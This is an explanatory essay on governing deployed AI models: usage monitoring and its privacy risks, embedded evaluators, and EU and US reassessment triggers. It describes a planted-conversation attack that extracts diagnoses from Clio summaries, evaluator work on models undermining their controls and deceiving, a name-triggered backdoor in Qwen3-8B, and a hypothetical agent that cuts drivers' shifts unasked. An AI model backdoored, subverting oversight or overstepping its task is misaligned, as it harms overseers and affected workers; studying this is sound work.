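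Usage and its effects on the economy were among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power. The usage indicators include how much people use a model, for what, and in which countries. A separate group of monitoring indicators includes whether a company discloses incidents of misuse and whether it promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith. Wan and colleagues finished scoring before October 2025, so their results don't reflect the usage figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026. They doubted that market pressure alone would make companies much more open about many of the most opaque topics. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do.

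### The objection from privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Critics of usage monitoring can fairly object that a system for analysing those conversations is also a surveillance system, and that the company or a government could later use it for other purposes. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio could threaten civil liberties if somebody misused it, and that some users may trust Anthropic less because it exists. They add that a summary can expose something sensitive about a small community without naming anyone in it.

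They reply that Clio exposes less than the alternatives, because staff see summaries of groups of chats without having to read individual ones, and only some staff have access. These limits depend on the company continuing to observe them. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as one of its protections, but Anthropic's Economic Index now compares US states. State totals don't identify anyone, but the change suggests that users shouldn't assume a company's current limits are permanent.

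Grouping conversations doesn't always protect the people in them either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran on their own computers, using invented medical conversations mixed with real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to be grouped with that person's and draw the diagnosis into the group's summary. This worked for up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and the extracted diagnoses were almost always correct. The attack worked less often when the system analysed more conversations.

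The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and described defences it was exploring. As part of its August 2026 pilot with outside research groups, Anthropic had an independent team audit the system's privacy, and the team could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider whether an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant conversations in a study whose design they already know. They say Clio's privacy therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, potentially millions, and cite a claim that malicious actors already do this routinely.

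Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A method M has this property, with parameter ε, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, a summary that had a 10% chance of appearing without your conversations would have at most about an 11% chance with them, so anyone reading it would learn almost nothing about you in particular. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's detailed written summaries, but Annamalai and colleagues point to another system, URANIA, that provides formal guarantees. These guarantees require adding random noise, which tends to hide small groups.

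Another option is to study only conversations that people have agreed to share. Researchers often use WildChat, a public dataset of such conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues found that it contains an unusually large number of requests for image-generation prompts. A regulator relying on it would get a skewed picture of ordinary use.

The privacy objection seems strongest against abuse searches, which can lead staff to a particular person's conversations. Those searches also have the clearest benefits, since statistics alone would not have stopped the spam network. That is a reason to keep the searches but have outsiders check how often staff open conversations and how often their suspicions are wrong. Published statistics on broad groups pose much less risk and don't need account-level detail.

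### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR had started work under this arrangement by mid-October and that METR will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and office space, and Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

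OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

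Critics doubt that either arrangement is strong enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees about the broken promise but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

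The evaluations are of limited use for tracking changes of use, mainly because of what they cover. Amodei described the evaluators' role as checking safety commitments, reporting incidents and assessing the alignment of models and their training. That role doesn't require them to study what customers do, although employee-like access might in principle include some usage records. OpenAI's assessors may look at its monitoring systems, which could show how well it detects problems, but the Apollo and Transluce projects concern the models' own behaviour.

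This focus follows from the reasons for embedding evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends starting with model alignment and with the monitoring and security of agents inside the company. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

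These programmes bring outsiders in during training and internal use, but customers start changing how they use a model after its release. To study those changes at Anthropic, researchers have to go through the separate usage-data pilot, which the company plans to open to more of them. A team in the pilot could ask how many people use Claude to rank job applicants, and would receive summaries of groups of conversations. It would still have to ask the employers whether anyone read the lowest-ranked applications.

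## What change should set off a new assessment?

Suppose a team in that pilot found that the number of people using Claude to rank job applicants had doubled in a year. Anthropic would have no fixed rule for deciding whether to test the model again. Such a rule would be a reassessment trigger, a stated event or threshold after which somebody has to test or certify a model or system again. Existing triggers mostly depend on changes to the model, the software around it or the provider's description of its purpose. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models does name a change in use as a reason to reassess, but sets no threshold.

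### No certificate to renew

An inspector can compare an altered lift with the description in its certificate. Most general-purpose models have no such document. The AI Act requires only high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks before release that they meet the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that general-purpose systems therefore have no assessed purpose to measure a change against.

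The nearest substitute is the developer's system card, which records how a model scored on certain tests but doesn't normally list the later changes that would make those scores out of date. Because the developer certified nothing, it can truthfully say after a year of new tools, instructions and customers that nothing it certified has changed.

High-risk systems in the EU and medical devices in the United States do have a baseline, and the rules on when to reassess them are more developed.

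### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An update that doesn't change the purpose can still count if, for example, it makes a hiring system less accurate for older applicants.

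A system must go through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if it stays with its current deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. For hiring systems, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself. Repeating it may take less work, because under EU product guidance cited by CERRE, a manufacturer need not redo tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

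Planned changes don't require a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, and included in the technical documentation. A CV-screening system could adjust itself every night to recruiters' feedback without a new assessment, as long as it stayed within the limits the provider had assessed.

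The wording leaves room for argument about how much effect a change must have. Under the definition, a change counts when it affects compliance. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A provider following the recital would have to reassess before anyone had shown that the change did any harm. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. *Article 96*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act, and those on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026.

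Whether the Act covers older systems depends on a similar question. Under the European Union's amendments of July 2026, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A recital in the original Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A software firm that sells its recruiting agent in November 2027 therefore has a reason not to change the agent afterwards, even to fix faults.

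### A hiring system used for promotions

CERRE applies the test to a hypothetical retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor had the system assessed for ranking outside candidates for entry-level shop jobs. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance data, which the system was never trained or validated on, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings.

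This is probably a substantial modification. The purpose has changed, because the Act lists promotion decisions separately from recruitment. The new data and the video feature could also change the system's accuracy and bias, so its compliance is in doubt too. Nothing suggests that the vendor planned for these changes.

The paper then varies the case so that only one thing changes at a time, and the answer becomes much less clear.

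| Change | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies | The purpose grows wider but is still recruitment |
| HR retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
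| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly, but the first assessment may have allowed for the upgrade |

Whether each change calls for a new assessment depends largely on what the vendor wrote down at the start. If the vendor's assessment covered every type of vacancy, a range of cut-offs and a procedure for replacing the model, the retailer could make all these changes without a new assessment. If it covered only entry-level jobs at one cut-off, several of the changes might require one. CERRE sees this as a strategic choice for vendors, since a broad assessment costs them more at the start, while a narrow one leaves more of the reassessment to their customers.

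A vendor could abuse this by writing an assessment so broad that nothing falls outside it. But the assessment is supposed to rest on evidence, so a vendor that claims to cover warehouse managers should have tested the system on applications for those jobs. How well this prevents abuse will depend on whether regulators ask to see the tests.

The haulage company's recruiter is an even harder case. CERRE suggests that guidance should list changes to human oversight among the changes that may affect compliance. Recruiters who stop reading most applications have changed the oversight in practice, but the definition requires a change to the AI system, and nobody has changed the agent. A regulator might find that the company had used the agent improperly without finding that anyone had modified it.

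### Linked systems in a hospital

In the paper's other main example, a hospital uses four separately assessed systems from different vendors. System A rates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that rating when it advises on the dose of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set the alarm that warns when a patient deteriorates on the ward. The alarm is less sensitive for low-risk patients than for high-risk ones, so that nurses aren't overwhelmed. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

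The vendor of A then recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned the update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But B and C now receive ratings that mean something slightly different from the ones they were tested with.

An improvement in A could make C worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A used to rate 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates only 200 that way. Of the 100 patients who move to the lower class, ten will deteriorate. If C catches 95% of deteriorations with the sensitive alarm and 80% with the looser one, it will catch eight of those ten on average, down from 9.5. The looser alarm will also disturb nurses less often, but nobody has decided that this benefit justifies missing more deteriorations.

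No vendor has made a substantial modification, so none has to reassess on that ground. CERRE leaves open who should be responsible, though it points to the Act's rules on monitoring after release and on written agreements between suppliers. A data-drift alarm was no use in the haulage company's case, but it could help here because the mix of ratings that reaches C has changed. The hospital is best placed to install one because only it sees all four systems.

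Small updates to a single system can add up in a similar way. Suppose that a provider reassesses a system whenever an update lowers its accuracy by more than two percentage points. If each update is compared only with the previous version, eight updates that each lower accuracy by half a point would leave the system four points worse without setting off a reassessment. Comparing each update with the version originally assessed would set one off at the fifth update. CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra work. It also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that providers don't avoid making improvements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft would benefit from that reading and are among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, but the incentive to avoid improvements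 is real.

### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI agree on changes with it in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for such changes have three parts, which the law firm Knobbe Martens describes in more detail.

- The description of modifications specifies what the manufacturer may change and which aspects of performance the changes will affect.
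- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose a device looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained version finds 94%, the manufacturer can release it without another application, but if it finds 90%, the plan doesn't permit its release. If the manufacturer wants the device to look for tumours as well, it can't rely on the plan, which covers only retraining on images from new scanners.

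Changes outside the plan go back to the FDA because it has seen no evidence about them. When it authorised the device, it reviewed the planned changes, the tests for them and the results that would count as good enough, but none of that work applies to tumours. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that departures from the agreed plan can also require a new submission, so a manufacturer can't make an approved change and skip the tests. The FDA must approve the plan before anyone uses it. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory affairs, the FDA accepts plans only through routes in which it decides whether to authorise the device.

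The European exception for planned changes rests on the same idea, but it involves less outside scrutiny in hiring. In the medical case a regulator has read the list of planned changes, while the provider of a hiring system normally assesses its own system and therefore its own list.

However, RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on research covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most makers of AI devices were not using change plans. The researchers called this a missed opportunity to improve the devices. One possible reason is that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before it has sold anything. That is difficult for a device that reads brain scans, and it would be harder for a general-purpose model, because the developer would have to predict what new uses its customers will come up with.

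### Triggers for the most capable models

Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) have no certificate to renew, so the triggers lead to new tests or disclosures.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. That term covers harm on a very large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies that sign the Code carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain time or amount of training, or when a model gains new tools. They also agree to update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, serious incidents, and a material change in how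 people use the model or build it into other systems.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, and amendments have brought it close to California's law. A customer's new use of an unchanged model doesn't trigger the reporting duty in either state.

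The companies' frameworks change often. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic's February 2026 version relies on risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis when a new model is significantly more capable. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute. Its September 2025 version calls for further assessment when an updated model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better.

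OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models, and existing ones if the company significantly changes the conditions of their release. Letting customers fine-tune a model or publishing its weights would count if the earlier safety reports no longer fitted the new conditions. This comes closer to tracking a change of use than a compute threshold does, because it accounts for the different risks an unchanged model can carry when different people use it. But it depends on what OpenAI permits, and customers can change how they use a model without asking permission.

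Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved from triggers based on multiples of compute towards ones based on judgements about ability. There are good technical reasons for this. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply with a different scaffold and no further training, so a trigger based on training compute would have missed the change. But an outsider with the right records could check whether compute had grown fourfold, while honest people may disagree about whether an ability is "meaningful".

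### Tests that outsiders can't match to models

All of these triggers depend on someone being able to compare the model in use with the one the developer tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked at whether outsiders could make this comparison for nine companies that offer their own models through an API. They call a change silent if it materially affects how the system behaves and the company doesn't disclose it.

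They asked 29 questions about each company's public documents, terms of service and API. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of a possible 37, and averaged 16.4.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Names model versions with a number or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents versions that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| Publishes which exact version each general name refers to | 2 |
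| Names the exact version it tested | 1 (in part) |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

The companies publish a lot of safety results, but outsiders have no way to connect those results to the model they are using. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't identify which of the dated versions in the API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic came closest to making this connection by stating that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, though some of the dangerous-ability scores in its card for that model are the highest from several internal versions.

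A general name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek released ten documented versions under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. A business that tested the first and never changed its own code would have ended up using a very different model. Other companies that host a model can introduce further differences. Microsoft's cloud, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

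Outsiders could try to detect changes by running their own tests, but six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be used to discourage it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for openness, explicitly bans benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who run such tests in good faith.

Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents, so any alteration produces a different code. An evaluator can note the hash during a test and ask for the same version later. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version the label identifies, but a false label would at least clearly break a promise.

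These results cover only what companies disclose. A company that retested after every update but published nothing could still score badly. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them. The finding that no company offers full verification is probably more reliable than the ranking, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to every score of zero.

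### A proposed three-part trigger

Abraham and Bucknall also propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty.

A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation if a model's scores on a set of benchmarks moved beyond a threshold, its refusals on a fixed set of safety questions changed significantly, or the model gained a dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the company to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts changed by more than an agreed amount. A component trigger would require the company to disclose, within a set time, any change to parts such as the system prompt, safety filters, search tools or the software that decides which model answers a request.

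It seems sensible for a developer's duty to depend on the kind of change it makes. A developer that had to repeat every test whenever it edited a system prompt would either stop making useful edits or stop reporting them. A dated log entry takes little effort, and customers can check the log for a possible cause when something goes wrong with their product.

The researchers acknowledge that a company can tune its model to do well on a fixed set of known questions while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the questions and letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones. Even an honest company could miss a problem if it relied on fixed questions. For example, prompts without the name Michael would not have revealed the German backdoor in Qwen3-8B.

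The proposal applies most directly to models that companies serve through an API. Its thresholds are illustrative, and extending it to downloaded models would need further work. None of the three triggers depends on what customers use the model for. If every customer of a chat service switched from recipes to medical advice overnight, the model's components and its answers to the fixed prompts would stay the same.

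### What each trigger depends on

The haulage company's case shows how the triggers differ.

| Basis | Examples | Would the hiring case set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A Commission guideline for modified models; Anthropic's 2024 policy | No, the software firm's fine-tuning was far too small |
| Ability or behaviour | Google DeepMind's 2025 framework; the capability and drift triggers of Abraham and Bucknall | Possibly after the fine-tuning, if the tests covered hiring |
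| Components | The compliance part of the EU's substantial modification test; the FDA's change plans; the component trigger of Abraham and Bucknall | Possibly when the software firm built or updated the agent, but not when the recruiter stopped reading |
| Declared purpose | The purpose part of the EU test | Only when the software firm began to sell the model for hiring |
| Observed use | One of the reasons in the Code of Practice for updating a report | Almost certainly not, since the Code deals with systemic risks |

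Some triggers belong in more than one row. California's "substantially modified" could refer to ability or components, depending on how a developer defines it. OpenAI's rule on release conditions concerns who gets access and on what terms, which is closest to a component. Anthropic's regular reports and the Code's periodic updates depend partly on the calendar. With a fixed date, nobody has to notice a change first, but a new use can spread widely in six months.

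The compute row shows how far a threshold can be from the case it is supposed to catch. Under the Commission's guideline, someone who modifies a general-purpose model may take on a developer's duties after using more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (pieces of words) that it processes. Suppose the original training used 15 trillion tokens, and the software firm made three passes over 5,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each:

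3 × 5,000 × 1,000 = 15 million tokens,

or one millionth of the original. The firm would have to train more than 300,000 times as much to reach the threshold, and its old prejudices against career gaps would have entered the model long before that.

So none of these triggers automatically requires a new assessment when use reaches a measured level. The Code of Practice comes closest, because a developer that discovers a material change in use may have to revisit its risk assessment. But the developer decides what counts as material, and a steady rise in CV screening would probably never qualify as a systemic risk.

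The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance after release, and what they find could lead them to correct a system. But a new conformity assessment is required only after a substantial modification. A CERRE paper notes that this is difficult for ordinary office assistants, which staff may gradually start using to compare job candidates without anyone deciding that they should. The paper recommends that the Commission's guidelines specify when such a habit brings an assistant under the high-risk rules.

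### What a trigger based on observed use could look like

A workable version would need a list of sensitive uses, a way to count them and a modest first response. For a chat service, it might work as follows.

1. Before release, the developer lists uses with serious consequences, such as ranking job applicants or interpreting medical symptoms, and records which of them its tests cover.
2. Each month, software classifies a random sample of conversations, with the privacy protections that Clio uses, and compares each listed use with the same month a year earlier.
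3. If a use that the tests don't cover passes a minimum number of conversations, or one that they do cover has doubled, authorised staff read a small sample to check.
4. If the change is real, the developer tests the model on that use and then publishes the results, adds safeguards or restricts the use.

The comparison with the previous year matters because use is seasonal. A month-to-month comparison would set off a new assessment every time students came back from their holidays. The minimum number matters for small providers. If the software firm went from two customers to four, its use would double even though little else had changed.

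Classifier errors would cause many of the false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 in a million sampled conversations really involve ranking applicants. The classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so it flags

900 + 4,995 = 5,895 conversations,

of which only about 15% are real. The developer can correct for this if it knows the error rates. Where F is the number flagged, N the size of the sample, s the share of real cases that the classifier finds and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, the estimated number of real cases is

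(F − fN) ÷ (s − f) = (5,895 − 5,000) ÷ 0.895 = 1,000.

Now suppose that users start to ask for more help with cover letters, the classifier wrongly flags some of these conversations, and f rises from 0.5% to 0.6% without anyone noticing. The classifier now flags 6,894 conversations, and the same formula, still using 0.5%, gives an estimate of about 2,116. The use being measured appears to have more than doubled, although it hasn't changed.

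Staff could find out which explanation is right by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Among 500, they would find about 133 real cases if use had truly doubled, but only about 65 if the classifier had got worse. At two minutes each, this would take around 17 hours. Strangers would also be reading conversations that contain other people's CVs, so the developer should do this only after an alarm and should publish how often it does.

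Chance would produce more false alarms. A developer that checked 50 uses every month, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, would get about six false alarms a year. That seems tolerable if each alarm leads to two days of reading, but much less so if it leads straight to a full assessment.

Counting the uses in a million conversations would cost only about $490 at the price that Tamkin and colleagues gave for Clio. Testing would cost far more, judging by the number of calls that Facchini needed for a single kind of decision. Developers earn money from the uses their customers choose, and one developer's test could spare hundreds of customers from each running their own. So developers have reason to pay for the testing, though they would object that they hadn't chosen the uses. Customers would still need to test what they had built on top of the model.

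A trigger like this also gives companies a reason not to count, since a company that never counts will never set it off. The rule would have to require the counting as well as the response. It would still miss downloaded models and business customers whose records the developer can't read, so those who build or run such systems would have to do their own counting.

Conversation counts would not have caught the haulage company's recruiter either, since the requests to the model stayed the same. The software firm would need a different measure, such as the share of low-ranked applications that somebody opens. If its assessment assumed that recruiters would read everything and the logs showed them opening only 20 of 80 low-ranked applications, the firm could ask why. Some of these alarms would be false too, because a recruiter might read printed copies. A recruiter might also prevent an alarm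 by opening every file for two seconds. Employees may reasonably dislike software that records which files they open, so the firm could report only totals for each customer.

In the EU, such measures could go into the monitoring plans that providers of high-risk systems must write. The EU's July 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish guidance on those plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring systems begin to apply. The template could include fields for which uses the provider counts and the number at which it would test again.

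## When does EU law move duties to whoever repurposes a model?

Only the provider of a high-risk system has to write a monitoring plan, and the provider isn't always the company that first released the system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. This works well when a company deliberately builds a hiring tool, but poorly when staff or an agent gradually start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding on it. Under a separate rule for changes to models, fine-tuning almost never makes anyone a provider.

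### Three ways to become a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider in one of these ways:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. If a payroll company resold the recruiting agent under its own brand, it would become the provider, though a contract could leave the duties with the software firm.
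- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards. The retailer that used an applicant-screening system for promotions, in CERRE's example, would probably replace the vendor as provider.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The text explicitly includes general-purpose systems, such as chat assistants.

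The new provider must carry out a conformity assessment, keep technical documentation, register the system in an EU database and monitor it after release. That is a lot of work for a small firm. The July 2026 amendments help a little by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management previously meant for the very smallest.

### What the original provider still has to supply

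When the duties move, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but remains the provider of the version it sells to everybody else. It also has to cooperate with the new provider. Under the amended text, this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted technical access for testing. If a developer's own tests had shown that its chat system marked down CVs with career gaps, it would have to tell a company that turned the system into a hiring tool. The amending law also made failure to cooperate a breach that can bring a fine.

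The original provider does not owe this help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores the restriction still becomes the provider and takes on all the duties. This protects developers who never wanted the use, but it may leave the companies that most need information about a system's weaknesses without a right to it.

CERRE notes that the Act doesn't specify where such a restriction must appear, or whether the developer has to back it up with technical safeguards. The Act also doesn't appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. A developer with thousands of API customers may therefore not know it owes anyone assistance until someone asks for it.

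The opt-out doesn't cover the written agreement that the Act requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, so it is unclear whether a developer that has forbidden high-risk changes must still help as a supplier.

The written-agreement rule exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require a European firm that built a hiring tool on downloaded Qwen weights to have an agreement with Alibaba. Airbnb and DoorDash have no commercial agreements with the developers of their Chinese models, which suggests that current practice is very different from what the rule requires. The download licence might count as the agreement, but few licences are likely to provide for technical access.

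Even without this help, the software firm would have some information to start from. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, developers must give companies that build on their models documentation about intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### A company that builds a CV-ranking tool

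The simplest of CERRE's four cases on general-purpose systems closely resembles the recruiting agent. A company licenses a chat system that was not placed on the market as high-risk and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt through the API, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate.

CERRE concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose, even though the system itself stayed the same. The new purpose is almost certainly high-risk, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

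The company might be a provider even without Article 25, because a firm that writes its own scaffold, prompts and interface around a rented model has arguably developed its own system. Its duties are the same either way, but the help it is entitled to from the developer may differ. If it has taken over the developer's system, the developer owes it documentation and access, unless the developer opted out. If it has built a new system around the developer's model, the two must specify the help in a written agreement, and the developer can't opt out.

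### Staff who compare candidates with a general assistant

In the next case, a company licenses the same chat system as an assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether these uses connect the assistant closely enough to hiring to make the employer a provider.

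This is difficult partly because a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes about it. The company with the CV-ranking tool writes new instructions and sales material, but HR staff who paste CVs into a chat window don't, so it is hard to argue that anyone has modified the intended purpose. An employer that issued a policy telling recruiters to draw up shortlists with the assistant would come closer to modifying it. On this reading, employers have an incentive to leave the practice unwritten, although applicants face the same risk either way.

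An exception in Article 6(3) may help separate high-risk uses from others. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, the exception covers systems that only do preparatory or organisational work, such as sorting documents, without assessing the particular case. It doesn't cover profiling, which roughly means evaluating people by automatically processing their personal data. Summarising one CV would probably count as preparation, but asking which five of sixty applicants to interview would not, and a table that scores candidates against each other probably wouldn't either. A provider has to document that its system qualifies before releasing it, but nobody does that when staff gradually start using a system in a new way.

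CERRE describes a similar problem at a university. Teachers use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, and grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. Scoring exams is a high-risk use, and a wrong sample solution could lower a whole class's marks, but the teachers never give the assistant any students' answers.

If the threshold for becoming a provider is low, many schools and employers have to carry out conformity assessments for software they only subscribe to. CERRE warns that this would go against the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. If the threshold is high, an employer could run every job application through a chatbot without taking on any high-risk duties, even the lighter ones of a deployer, because those apply only if the system is high-risk.

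### An agent that drifts into high-risk work

In CERRE's hardest case, a developer gives its assistant the ability to plan and use outside tools, and a company connects the resulting agent to its internal systems. The agent may then take steps that contribute to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that purpose.

Suppose a manager at the haulage company asks such an agent to reduce overtime. The agent reads the attendance records, ranks the drivers by reliability and gives those at the bottom fewer shifts. The Act lists the management of workers as a high-risk area, but the manager asked only about overtime, and the developer sold a general office agent.

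CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this situation because it depends on somebody having chosen the new purpose. There is a case for holding either company responsible. The haulage company connected the agent to the attendance records and could have withheld them. The developer added the new abilities and probably knew more about what the agent might do with them. CERRE asks the Commission to explain in its guidelines who should bear the duties.

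### Systems sold as good for everything

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May 2026, would place more duties on the original developer in some of these cases. Under paragraph 12, a system's intended purpose is determined by considering everything the provider publishes or signs, from sales material to contracts and usage policies. If these present the system as broadly usable and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses and the system is classified as high-risk. This applies particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

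A provider has to describe any limits on use clearly, concretely and consistently across all its material. It could not rely on terms of service that forbid using its assistant for hiring if its website shows a manager asking the assistant for the three best candidates.

This would change how Article 25 applies, because someone who gives a system a new purpose becomes its provider only if the system was not already high-risk. CERRE doesn't work through how the two would interact, but the likely results are as follows.

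| Case | Assistant that consistently excludes high-risk uses | Assistant promoted for any kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a CV-ranking tool | The company becomes the provider | The company is the provider of its tool, and the developer is the provider of a high-risk assistant |
| HR staff compare candidates | Unclear | The developer is the provider, and the employer is the deployer of a high-risk system |
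| An office agent ranks drivers | Unclear | Probably the same as for HR staff |

Under the draft, the answer would therefore be clear for assistants that developers promote without limits. But such an assistant would need a conformity assessment covering hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and other high-risk uses, so most developers would presumably prefer to exclude those uses. If a developer excluded them consistently, the assistant would not be classed as high-risk, and the developer could probably rely on the same exclusion to refuse help to a company that repurposed it. The informal cases would then be unclear again.

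### The argument that the user sets the purpose

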